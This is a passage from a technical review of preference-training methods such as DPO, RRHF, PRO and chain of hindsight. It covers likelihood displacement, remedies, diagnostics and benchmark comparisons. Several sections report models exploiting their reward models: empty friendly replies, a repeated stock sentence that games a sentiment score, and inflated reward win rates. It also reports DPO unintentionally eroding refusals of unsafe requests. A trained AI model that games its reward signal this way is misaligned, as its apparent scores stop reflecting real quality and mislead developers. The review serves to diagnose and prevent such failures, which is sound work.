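LLaMA had a BLEU score of 13.13 before any fine-tuning, so training on pairs without the SFT term left its text further from the references than no training. The reward model's scores barely reflected this. On the harmlessness part of the test data, BLEU fell from 12.05 to 6.94 while the reward rose from 62.96 to 67.20, so a developer who watched only the reward would have judged the damaged model better on that part. BLEU penalises good answers that are worded differently from the reference, but that is unlikely to explain scores as low as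 2 to 6.

Song and colleagues believe that the SFT term has much the same effect as the temperature because it gives the best response more weight. This would explain why removing the temperature alone did little harm.

An SFT term protects the model only if the responses it imitates are good. In the online variant of RRHF, Yuan and colleagues kept the SFT term while resampling every 32 steps, but the model still drifted into friendly, empty replies such as "That sounds great! I appreciate your help." The reward model scored these replies at 0.34, far above the −1.24 it gave the human-preferred responses in the dataset. Since the SFT term imitates whichever response the reward model ranks highest, it probably reinforced these replies as soon as the model began to produce them. The outputs' perplexity under GPT-2 medium, a separate small model, was about three times that of the human-preferred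 responses, and adding a KL penalty brought it down to roughly the same level.

### Likelihood displacement

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper describes it as benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

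Earlier researchers attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability during DPO to limited model capacity, long responses or the SFT phase. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. In each prompt, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

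| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens of a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None; other spellings of "yes" gained |

Training a model with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it answer "Yes". The effect also appeared without a prior SFT phase and with IPO instead of DPO.

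A language model has a vector for each token and an internal vector for the text so far, and the larger their dot product, the more probable the token. A DPO step on one-token answers moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose that "No" is preferred to "Never", and that "No" has the vector (−2, 1), "Never" has (−3, 0) and "Yes" has (2, 1), where the first number stands for agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), which points towards agreement because "Never" is the stronger denial. Adding (1, 1) to the text's vector changes the score of "Yes" by +3, "No" by −1 and "Never" by −3. If the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Never" were 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 before the step, they are about 0.86, 0.13 and 0.001 after it. The loss has fallen as intended, because "No" is now 126 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times.

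For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over all positions of the preferred and rejected responses. The formula has the same form as the condition that Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derived from gradients, under which the preferred response loses probability if $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. CHES needs no gradients, so it can be computed before training in one pass over the dataset.

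Researchers tested the CHES score by training three models on sets of 512 pairs taken from five points along its range. Sets with higher scores always caused larger falls in the log-probability of the preferred responses, while sets with low scores made those responses more probable. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict these falls. In pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response was often the longer one, so pairs in which people chose the shorter answer deserve particular attention.

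In their most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge preferred refusals. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. They acknowledge that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement may be harmless in many ordinary runs.

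*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* cites an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of preferred responses, because the average change in their log-probability equals a negative KL divergence. This holds if the reference model already matches the distribution the preferred responses came from, as it roughly does after SFT on them. Any change to the model's distribution then lowers their average log-probability, so a small early fall is not a concern. The low-CHES pairs show that DPO doesn't always cause a fall.

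### Why the reference model does not prevent it

DPO can shift probability far from the reference model, even though its derivation includes a KL penalty that should prevent this. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, proving that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset.

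Let $t$ be a response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The response contributes its reference probability times $t \log t$ to the KL divergence. These contributions sum to at least zero over all possible responses, but a single one can be negative, and $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The weaker objective therefore rewards the policy for making both responses in a pair less likely. Pipano and colleagues show that at its optimum every response in the dataset has at most 37 per cent of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Real runs stop before reaching the optimum.

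SquaredPO replaces $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, where $t$ is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. In the DPO loss, this changes each response's score from $\log t$ to $(\log t)/t$, which falls extremely fast as the response loses probability. With $\beta = 0.01$ and the preferred response unchanged, the loss is practically zero once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 6. DPO would need a gap of about 2,400 to reach the same value. Because $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t = e$, training also pushes the preferred response's probability back down if it rises by more than a factor of $e$.

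Pipano and colleagues compared the methods by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 judged the results against the starting model.

| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Neither method clearly improved on the starting model, so the experiment measures protection from damage and provides little evidence about learning. After one pass, the two were almost equal on AlpacaEval 2, at 29.6 per cent for DPO and 29.2 for SquaredPO. The small $\beta$ probably contributed to DPO's decline. At 0.01, a pair's push falls to about a quarter of its initial strength only once the gap has widened by 200, or nearly 7 per token over a 30-token summary. The researchers tuned no settings for SquaredPO and ran the main comparison on a single model and dataset.

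### Remedies and their costs

An SFT term needs almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates the preferred response's log-probability. On pairs, PRO gives the term a weight of 0.05, yet adding the term more than doubled BLEU. The developer has to tune the weight, and too large a weight can raise the probability of the rejected response along with that of the preferred one. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals.

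Filtering the data raised the refusal rate more. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked as well, but the refusal rate dropped when they kept more. Few developers can discard 85 per cent of their data, although other datasets may contain fewer near-duplicate pairs. More varied answers also solved the problem. DPO raised the probability of the preferred responses when it was trained on human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from many different models.

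A floor on the preferred response's probability works like an SFT term that switches on only when necessary. Pal and colleagues proposed one in 2024 under the name DPO-Positive. With $s_\theta$ for the reference-relative score, the loss can be written as

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)] - \lambda \max(0, -s_\theta(y_w))\big)$$

While the preferred response is at least as probable as under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss is the DPO loss. Below that probability, the upward push on the preferred response grows from $\beta$ to $\beta + \lambda$, in both cases multiplied by the pair's weight. In the earlier example with $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$, $\lambda = \beta/4$ is the smallest value that stops the preferred response from falling, and a larger value raises it back to the floor set by the reference model. The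 loss needs no model beyond DPO's reference, but Pipano and colleagues object that penalties of this kind add a setting to tune. The floor also protects only responses in the dataset and doesn't control which other texts gain probability.

A limit on the gap restricts how far training can push a rejected response down. SLiC-HF stops pushing at a gap of 1, and IPO stops at a fixed distance from the reference model's gap. Some methods for mathematics training instead set a lower limit on the scores of wrong solutions. Razin and colleagues still found displacement with IPO, because a limit on the gap doesn't prevent both probabilities from falling as it widens. A limit that is too tight also leaves pairs in the wrong order. Adding a margin to a logistic loss, as SimPO and CPO do, by contrast keeps the push strong until the gap is wider.

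A KL penalty measured on the model's own fresh samples covers whatever the model has started to write, which explains why a coefficient as small as 0.01 could restrain RRHF's online variant. The penalty requires memory for a reference model, and the developer has to tune its strength. Yuan and colleagues add that training on fresh samples is slower, because the program alternates between generating text and updating the model, and that the developer also has to tune the interval between samples.

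Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but the validation loss doesn't reliably show when to stop. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for one epoch, the win rate rose and then fell while the test loss was still improving. A developer therefore has to generate and judge answers from several checkpoints. Waiting for a bad run to recover is unlikely to help. In the experiment by Pipano and colleagues, 99.63 per cent of the preferred responses that lost probability in DPO's first epoch lost more in every later epoch. With SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21 per cent.

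### What to log

The loss on the training pairs measures only how far apart the two scores are, so it can look normal during any of the failures described above. The table lists more informative measurements. Fresh samples are answers that the current model writes to held-out prompts.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred responses, compared with the start | Keeps falling after a small initial drop | Likelihood displacement |
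| Log-probability of rejected responses | Falls by much more than preferred ones rise | The gap is widening mainly by pushing down |
| Average reference-relative score of fresh samples | Rises quickly | The model now writes texts that the reference model rarely would |
| Reward of fresh samples | Far above the best training responses | The model is exploiting the reward model |
| Perplexity of fresh samples under a separate model | Rises sharply | The text is degenerating, or the training responses were poor |
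| Length and refusal rate of fresh samples | Drift in one direction | Length bias, or displaced refusals |
| Win rate against the starting model | Falls while the validation loss improves | Training has gone on too long |

High perplexity is hard to interpret without a second measurement, such as reward. RRHF's online variant had a perplexity of 63.78, and LLaMA had a similar perplexity of 67.12 after ordinary RRHF training on its own poor samples. But the online variant's reward was 0.34, higher than any plausible human answer would score, while LLaMA's was −1.34.

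Ranking accuracy shows whether a ranking loss is working. RRHF reached 61.75 per cent. The reward model's 68.49 per cent is a more sensible target than 100 because people's labels are noisy. RRHF closed about 70 per cent of the gap between Alpaca and the reward model.

Ranking accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model writes. PPO, starting from the same Alpaca model, reached the same average reward as RRHF (−1.03) with a ranking accuracy of only 46.03 per cent. Chen and colleagues, who found that preference-trained open models rank poorly, use the measure to study training and explicitly do not recommend it as a test of quality. Higher accuracy is a good sign only while the model is still close to its starting point.

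For DPO, developers should log accuracy by summed score and accuracy by reference-relative score separately, because only the first shows whether the better response has become more probable than the worse one.

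## Results on dialogue and summarisation

Most of the studies that introduced these methods compared a new loss with little besides SFT and RLHF. In 2023, Song and colleagues trained the same base model, LLaMA-7B, on the HH dialogues with SFT, RLHF, CoH, DPO, RRHF and their own method, PRO. Of these studies, theirs is therefore the closest to a direct comparison of ranking losses, DPO and chain of hindsight.

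### Six methods on one model

The table gives the average score from the evaluation reward model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Song and colleagues trained each method on HH's own pairs, then again on lists of three, in which Alpaca or ChatGPT wrote the extra response and a different reward model ranked the three responses. For the lists, the SFT row shows the result of SFT on the top-ranked response alone.

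| Method | BLEU, pairs | Reward, pairs | Reward, with Alpaca | Reward, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21.80 | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 21.19 | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| CoH | 24.06 | 45.00 | 47.15 | 55.58 |
| DPO | 22.62 | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| RRHF | 20.91 | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| PRO | 21.54 | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

When trained on preference pairs, PRO scores 2.6 points higher than DPO and 6.5 points higher than SFT, while RLHF scores barely higher than SFT. Alpaca-7B scores 52.72 without any HH training, the same as LLaMA after DPO, so the choice of starting model matters about as much here as the choice of loss.

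The added responses help every method but change their ranking. DPO leads by half a point on the lists with an Alpaca response, and PRO leads by almost four on the lists with a ChatGPT response. Song and colleagues write in the table's caption that PRO consistently earns more reward than every fine-tuned baseline, which the Alpaca column contradicts. The table has one figure per method and no spread across runs, so a gap of half a point means little.

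SFT on the top response comes close to the best methods on both kinds of list and beats RRHF on both. RRHF's loss is that same SFT loss plus a pairwise ranking term, so the ranking term seems to have hurt performance in these runs, although it helped in the ablation by Yuan and colleagues. The cause may be the balance between the two terms, which depends on whether the code sums or averages the SFT loss. This is at least as likely as Song and colleagues' explanation, which is that RRHF relies on pairs and so misses differences across a whole list. A list of three contains only three pairs, and DPO also works on pairs without a similar drop in performance.

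The data had a larger effect than the loss. Moving from pairs to lists that included a ChatGPT response raised DPO's score by 11.4 points. With those lists, DPO, RRHF and SFT on the top response scored within one point of each other.

The HH test data has one part on harmlessness and three on helpfulness, named base, online and rejection. The table shows the rewards on each part for the models trained on pairs.

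| Part of the test data | SFT | CoH | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 55.96 | 45.47 | 54.43 | 53.98 | 62.96 |
| Helpful, base | 41.36 | 39.03 | 50.13 | 48.23 | 48.51 |
| Helpful, online | 54.08 | 52.63 | 54.09 | 56.44 | 59.02 |
| Helpful, rejection | 47.08 | 46.57 | 53.04 | 52.51 | 53.28 |

PRO beats DPO by 8.5 points on the harmless part and 4.9 on the online part. The two are level on the rejection part, and DPO is ahead on the base part. Song and colleagues think harmlessness is easier for PRO because it depends mostly on politeness and style, whereas helpfulness needs knowledge that a 7-billion-parameter model lacks. However, PRO has the lowest BLEU of the six methods on the harmless part (12.05, against 16.29 for DPO), and removing its SFT term raised the reward there while making the text much worse. Some of PRO's lead may therefore come from the reward model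 giving higher scores to certain kinds of refusal.

Song and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare PRO's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, but not with those of rival methods. GPT-4 preferred PRO's answer in 55.0 per cent of comparisons and the dataset's in 40.6. The three human annotators preferred PRO's in 22.5 per cent and the dataset's in 21.25, and called the rest ties. The human percentages for each part of the data are all multiples of five, which suggests 20 prompts per part and would give PRO 18 wins and 17 losses. Song and colleagues conclude that both kinds of judge significantly favour PRO, but the human annotators showed no clear preference.

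### Chain of hindsight against RLHF

Liu and colleagues, who proposed CoH, relied mainly on human evaluation. Their base models were GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and OPT, a family of open models from Meta. Their 75 labellers compared an output from CoH with one from a baseline and either chose the better one or called a tie.

The labellers judged summaries of Reddit posts on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives percentages averaged over these criteria, and the remainder are ties.

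| Baseline | Summaries: CoH preferred | Summaries: baseline preferred | Dialogue: CoH preferred | Dialogue: baseline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 57.5 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 15.2 |
| SFT | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 13.9 |
| RLHF | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

Excluding ties, CoH beat RLHF in about 60 per cent of the summary comparisons and 61 per cent of the dialogue comparisons. Most of this advantage remained when CoH used only "Good" and "Bad" labels, without the longer feedback phrases. In that case, CoH won 42.4 per cent of the summary comparisons and RLHF won 32.1 per cent.

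The lead on summaries was 7 points for accuracy, 16 for coherence and 20 for coverage. A longer summary covers more of the post and has more room for errors, so a difference in length alone could produce this pattern.

RLHF also looks like a weak baseline in these figures. On summaries, CoH led RLHF by 14.5 points, plain SFT by 15.8 and conditional SFT by 12.7. Judged by these margins, PPO added very little to SFT, as in Song and colleagues' table. RLHF did better on dialogue, where CoH led it by 13.5 points and led SFT by 20.3.

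Liu and colleagues considered it too expensive to have people chat with the models in the dialogue test. Instead, they took the preferred dialogues from HH, kept the human messages, and replaced each model turn with an answer from the model under test. A person's second message may therefore respond to something that model never said. This probably favours a model whose answers resemble the originals, since the conversation then still makes sense.

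A further experiment compared models trained on open preference datasets with Koala, a chatbot trained by SFT on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The test used held-out questions from Koala's own source. CoH on the preference datasets matched Koala in human ratings, while SFT and conditional SFT on the same datasets were rated well below it, so CoH made up for weaker data in this test. Combining CoH with Koala's data beat Koala alone.

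### Why chain of hindsight wins one comparison and loses the other

CoH beat SFT and RLHF in Liu and colleagues' study but finished almost 4 points below both in Song and colleagues' table, where it had the lowest reward in all three columns. The results differ most on harmlessness. In Song and colleagues' results, CoH trailed SFT by 10.5 points on harmlessness and scored below LLaMA before any fine-tuning (45.47 against 51.16), but it trailed SFT by only 0.5 to 2.3 points on the three helpfulness parts. Among Liu and colleagues' labellers, CoH's lead over SFT was larger on harmlessness (44.0 per cent to 18.6) than on helpfulness (34.7 to 19.6).

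CoH trains the model to write harmful answers after a bad label and relies on the good label to prevent them. If the good label had little effect in Song and colleagues' run, for instance because the prompt was worded differently from the training templates, the model would give harmful answers and its harmlessness score would drop the most. This is a guess, but it fits the results.

The judges also differed. CoH has the highest BLEU on pairs, 24.06 against 21.80 for SFT, so its answers were the closest to the dataset's preferred ones. But those preferred answers are not especially good, since the reward model in the RRHF study scored them at −1.24, below Alpaca with no preference training (−1.18). A model that imitates them well will get good ratings from people who compare it with other models trained on the same data, especially in conversations built around those answers, but mediocre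 scores from a reward model that favours the style of newer assistants.

Song and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on HH alone, while Liu and colleagues trained GPT-J on a mix of three datasets. Model size is a weaker explanation for their different results. Liu and colleagues found that CoH does slightly worse than SFT on small models, but GPT-J and LLaMA-7B are nearly the same size. Each group was also more familiar with its own method than with the other's. Liu and colleagues say they tuned every baseline carefully, but Song and colleagues ran CoH as one of five baselines.

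It is therefore plausible that human judges prefer CoH to SFT when GPT-J is fine-tuned on the mixture of data that Liu and colleagues used. The case for choosing CoH over DPO or a ranking loss is much weaker, because Liu and colleagues did not compare it with either, and Song and colleagues found that it performed worse than both.

### RRHF against PPO

Yuan and colleagues compared RRHF with PPO from three starting models, each with 7 billion parameters. The same reward model ranked RRHF's training data, supplied PPO's reward and scored the finished models. Scores closer to zero are better.

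| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca after SFT on HH | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

RRHF and PPO tie when they start from Alpaca. RRHF's largest lead is on LLaMA, where PPO had only the model's own poor samples to learn from, while RRHF also had the two responses in the dataset. That gap is due more to the difference in data than to the difference in losses. Best-of-4 sampling from Alpaca, with no preference training, scored −0.97, better than either method in the table. RRHF matched it (−0.96) when its training samples were drawn from Alpaca by ordinary random sampling.

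People compared 100 pairs of answers from RRHF and PPO models, both trained from Alpaca. RRHF won 27, PPO won 25 and 48 were ties. With 52 decided comparisons, RRHF's true share of wins could be anywhere from about 38 to 66 per cent, so the result can't show that the methods are equal. RRHF also beat the dataset's preferred responses by 59 to 11, with 30 ties. However, language models wrote those responses, and Alpaca already outscored them before RRHF training. The human comparisons didn't include Alpaca itself, so they don't show how much of this win comes from RRHF.

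Yuan and colleagues ran a second comparison on a simpler task, in which GPT-2 continues film reviews and a sentiment classifier rewards positive text. The SFT model scored 0.539, PPO without a KL penalty 0.796 and RRHF 0.861. An online version of RRHF reached 0.990 by ending many reviews with the sentence "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone." Its perplexity was 32.1, slightly lower than the SFT model's 35.5, so perplexity did not reveal the repetition. With a KL penalty of 0.1, PPO and online RRHF scored almost the same (0.626 and 0.635).

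Their chatbot Wombat was given a small test of instruction following, the 80 questions of the Vicuna set. Wombat scored 616 points against 567 for Alpaca, and 612 against 574 for a version of Alpaca trained by SFT on ChatGPT's answers. It lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669. The comparison with the ChatGPT-trained Alpaca is the most useful, because both models learned from ChatGPT's writing but only Wombat also learned from a ranking. Wombat's total was 68 points lower against ChatGPT than against the original Alpaca, so these scores are only comparable within a pair of models.

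### LiPO against DPO and SLiC

Liu, Qin and colleagues controlled the data much more tightly. They trained with every loss on the same lists of eight responses, using every pair in each list for the pairwise losses. They tested the later version of SLiC, which has no SFT term, so their results don't apply directly to SLiC-HF.

The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which PaLM 2, a Google language model, preferred the trained model's output to the SFT target. The trained model was T5, an older Google text model, in two sizes. The 95 per cent intervals are about plus or minus one percentage point.

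| Loss | Summaries, 770 million | Summaries, 11 billion | HH, 770 million | HH, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC, later version | 67.2 | – | 42.1 | – |
| DPO, all pairs | 67.1 | 82.4 | 44.8 | 68.8 |
| Plackett-Luce with DPO's score | 67.1 | 82.0 | 43.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 83.8 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

LiPO-λ scores highest in every column, but its lead is clearly larger than the uncertainty only on HH with the small policy, where it beats DPO by 3.1 points. Using the larger policy makes a much bigger difference, adding about 15 points on summaries and over 20 on dialogue for the three losses tested at both sizes. Some losses do perform badly. Training each response's score to match its label, without comparing responses, reached only 39.9 per cent on summaries and 22.0 on HH.

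Liu, Qin and colleagues also report win rates from the reward model that had labelled the lists. It scored the small LiPO-λ model's response above the dataset's preferred response on 92.6 per cent of HH prompts, while PaLM 2 favoured the LiPO-λ response on 47.9 per cent. They used PaLM 2 as a second judge because they expected the policy to exploit the reward model, and the 45-point gap suggests that it did. They also used the reward model to choose which checkpoint of each run to keep. The RRHF study relied on its ranking model in the same way, so its automatic scores probably overstate progress too. Song and colleagues' use of two reward models helps, although both can share a bias.

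In a further test, people chose the best of three outputs and rated each from 1 to 5. The table shows how often they chose each one, with its average rating in brackets. The percentages don't add up to 100 because some tasks had no winner.

| Task and model size | DPO, all pairs | Plackett-Luce | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770 million | 19% (3.63) | 16% (3.67) | 40% (3.80) |
| HH, 770 million | 20% (3.66) | 20% (3.66) | 27% (3.72) |
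| Summaries, 11 billion | 25% (3.86) | 19% (3.81) | 27% (3.90) |

The design of the comparison exaggerates LiPO-λ's lead of 40 per cent to 19. DPO and Plackett-Luce use the same score and performed almost identically under both automatic judges, so they probably wrote similar summaries and split the votes of raters who preferred that kind. Vote splitting doesn't affect the ratings, which show a gap of 0.17 on a five-point scale for the small model and 0.04 for the large one. LiPO-λ is probably better than DPO on small models, but its advantage nearly vanishes at 11 billion parameters.

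### Newer comparisons

Tests from 2026 use stronger models and judges. Viano and colleagues compared losses on three models and two benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. One of their rating-based losses, either RDPO or ML-RDPO, came first in five of the six combinations. RPO, which also uses ratings, came first in the sixth, and DPO, IPO and SimPO came first in none. The winning losses used ratings, which DPO doesn't, so the result supports collecting ratings but doesn't show that one loss makes better use of the same data.

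As in the T5 experiments, listwise losses have a smaller advantage when the baseline is strong. In the multilingual tests by Lee and colleagues, they beat DPO by a wide margin in Swahili, where DPO did badly, and by a narrow margin in Chinese.

The comparison between PPO and DPO remains unsettled. Zeng and colleagues reproduce an earlier study's HH test, judged by GPT-4, in which PPO won 42 comparisons, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. They take this, together with theory, as evidence that reinforcement learning is needed to get the most from a model. If the table counts 100 comparisons, a lead of at least 12 among the 72 decided ones would arise by chance about one time in six if the methods were equally good. Song and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset, with DPO 3.8 points ahead of RLHF. PPO has many settings and is easy to run badly, so a study in which it barely improves on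 SFT is weak evidence against PPO.

Zeng and colleagues also describe Nash learning, which drops the Bradley-Terry model. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then looks for a policy that no other policy can beat under those predictions. In a summarisation test, Nash learning won 59.8 per cent of comparisons against RLHF. Win rates in many of these studies are similar. CoH won roughly 60 per cent of the decided comparisons against RLHF, and PPO won 58 per cent against DPO.

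### Tuning effort and length

Differences in tuning could account for margins of that size, and none of these studies gave every method the same number of trial runs. Yuan and colleagues tried several weights and sampling methods for RRHF, but ran PPO with the settings that the trlX library supplied for a different 6-billion-parameter model. Viano and colleagues tested five values for the extra setting in each of their two main methods on one model and reused the best value on the other two models, but left DPO at its usual β of 0.1. IPO needed length normalisation, a β of 0.8 and a learning rate ten times lower before it gave good results, which shows that a method can do badly at settings chosen for another.

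Using the same settings for every method doesn't make the comparison fair either. Liu, Qin and colleagues set β to 0.05 for every loss. But LiPO-λ multiplies each pair's gradient by a weight below 1, and Plackett-Luce distributes its gradient differently from DPO on all pairs, so the same β and learning rate change the model by different amounts. A fairer test would give each method the same number of trial runs, choose its settings on one set of prompts with one judge, and report the result on other prompts with another judge.

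Answer length can also affect the results, because people and language-model judges often prefer longer answers and the losses differ in how much length they encourage. Without a correction, a method can win by writing more, and a developer who wants short answers might choose the wrong loss. Among the founding studies, only SLiC-HF compared outputs of similar length, in its human evaluation of summaries. Song and colleagues cut every answer off at 128 tokens, which hides part of any difference in length and can penalise a model that writes long answers.

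### What open models use

Developers of open models don't treat these methods as mutually exclusive. Zeng and colleagues describe how training for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, starts with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems that a program can check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained only this way, mixed languages in its answers and wrote poorly, so DeepSeek's developers added SFT and preference training in the last stages of training DeepSeek-R1. Preference training is used more narrowly here than in the 2023 studies, where it was the main way of improving a model after SFT.

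Viano and colleagues trace RPO to the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B, an open model from Nvidia released in 2024. RPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the rating gap between two responses into a probability that the higher-rated one is preferred, then trains the model's implied probability to match it. A rating gap of 1 gives a target of 73 per cent, so the loss stops strengthening the model's preference once it reaches that figure. In Viano and colleagues' tests, RPO was the best method for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval but fell behind in the other five combinations of model and benchmark, and they found it hard to tune.

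## Results on reasoning tasks

In dialogue and summarisation, people or a reward model have to judge which response is better. For mathematics problems with known answers, a program can do this by comparing each solution's final answer with the known one. The language model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program ranks every correct solution above every incorrect one. The model can then be trained on these rankings with a ranking loss or DPO.

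These labels are easy to produce but imprecise. A wrong solution may contain nine correct steps and one arithmetic error, but a loss that lowers the solution's probability lowers the probability of all ten steps. A correct answer may also come from bad reasoning or from guessing, which succeeds one time in four on a question with four options.

### How well models rank their own solutions

In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that has learned to solve problems through SFT also gives right solutions higher scores than wrong ones. They fine-tuned four LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Each model then wrote three right and three wrong solutions to every training problem, and the researchers compared the length-normalised scores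 in all nine right-wrong pairs. The right solution scored higher in only 68 to 73 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, although the models had trained on these problems. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the figure was 62 per cent.

The models that solved more problems also ranked solutions better, with a correlation of 0.93 on GSM8K and 0.98 on ECQA. Wang and colleagues therefore hoped that training models to rank solutions better would also help them solve more problems. The correlations are based on only four models, though, and a stronger model would probably do better at both tasks anyway. On ECQA, ranking accuracy ranged only from 61.6 to 62.3 per cent, while the share of questions answered correctly ranged from 70.4 to 74.8 per cent.

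### A contrastive loss with two kinds of constraint

Their method, alignment fine-tuning (AFT), adds a ranking loss to the SFT loss on the worked solution. With $s$ for the length-normalised score, $P$ for the right solutions and $N$ for the wrong ones, the ranking loss is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{p \in P} \sum_{n \in N} e^{s_n - s_p}\Big)$$

When there is only one right solution, this loss is the same as the first contrast in PRO. When there are several, a single logarithm covers every pair of right and wrong solutions, and the pairs in which the wrong solution outscores the right one by the most contribute most to the gradient.

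Wang and colleagues found that this loss ruins the model if nothing limits how far it lowers the scores of wrong solutions. The model wrote those solutions itself, and most of their text is decent. They tried two constraints to limit this.

The detached constraint treats the scores of wrong solutions as constants when computing the gradient. The loss still compares right solutions with wrong ones, but training can reduce it only by raising the scores of the right ones. The constraint adds no hyperparameters.

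The boundary constraint lets a wrong solution's score fall, but only to a floor, which lies a distance $\beta$ below the lowest-scoring right solution. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with DPO's.) It adds a second term to each pair:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{p \in P} \sum_{n \in N} \big[e^{s_n - s_p} + e^{T - s_n}\big]\Big), \qquad T = 2 s_{\min} - 2\beta - s_p$$

Here $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score among the right solutions. If the only right solution has a score of −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.15, the value Wang and colleagues chose most often, the floor is −0.65. The table shows the push on a wrong solution's score under each version of the loss.

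| Score of the wrong solution | No constraint | Detached | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −0.52 | 0 | −0.16 |
| −0.65 | −0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.80 | −0.43 | 0 | +0.09 |

Without a constraint, the downward push on the wrong solution weakens only slightly as its score falls. At −0.80 it already ranks below the correct solution, but it still gets about four fifths of the push it got at −0.40. Length-normalised scores differ by only a few tenths, which is too little to flatten an exponential loss.

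### Results with right and wrong labels

Wang and colleagues compared AFT with plain SFT and with SFT on the worked solutions plus every correct solution the model had sampled. The second baseline uses no wrong solutions. They tested on GSM8K, ECQA and AQUA, a set of algebra problems. Averaged over the three datasets and four models, SFT on correct samples improved accuracy over plain SFT by 2.0 points, AFT with the detached constraint by 2.3 and AFT with the boundary constraint by 2.2.

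Adding the comparison with wrong solutions therefore improved results by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, less than the usual spread between repeat runs. Wang and colleagues regard SFT on correct samples as a form of alignment because it raises the scores of many correct solutions.

### Results with ranked solutions

Right-or-wrong labels give the same score to a solution with one mistake and a solution that is wrong throughout. To rank solutions more finely, Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 1,000 GSM8K training problems. ChatGPT, given the reference answer, rated each solution out of ten, taking off one point for each wrong step, and the researchers averaged three ratings per solution. They checked 20 examples by hand and found the ratings agreed well with their own judgement.

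For this data, the AFT loss covers every pair in the ranking, with a floor for each worse response. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved. Accuracy is low throughout because the training set is small and the models date from 2023.

| Method | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20.82 | 24.12 | 24.08 | 30.28 | 24.83 |
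| SFT on correct samples | 25.09 | 28.21 | 28.25 | 34.53 | 29.02 |
| RRHF | 7.51 | 9.92 | 9.21 | 13.35 | 10.00 |
| PRO | 18.73 | 20.34 | 21.40 | 23.55 | 21.00 |
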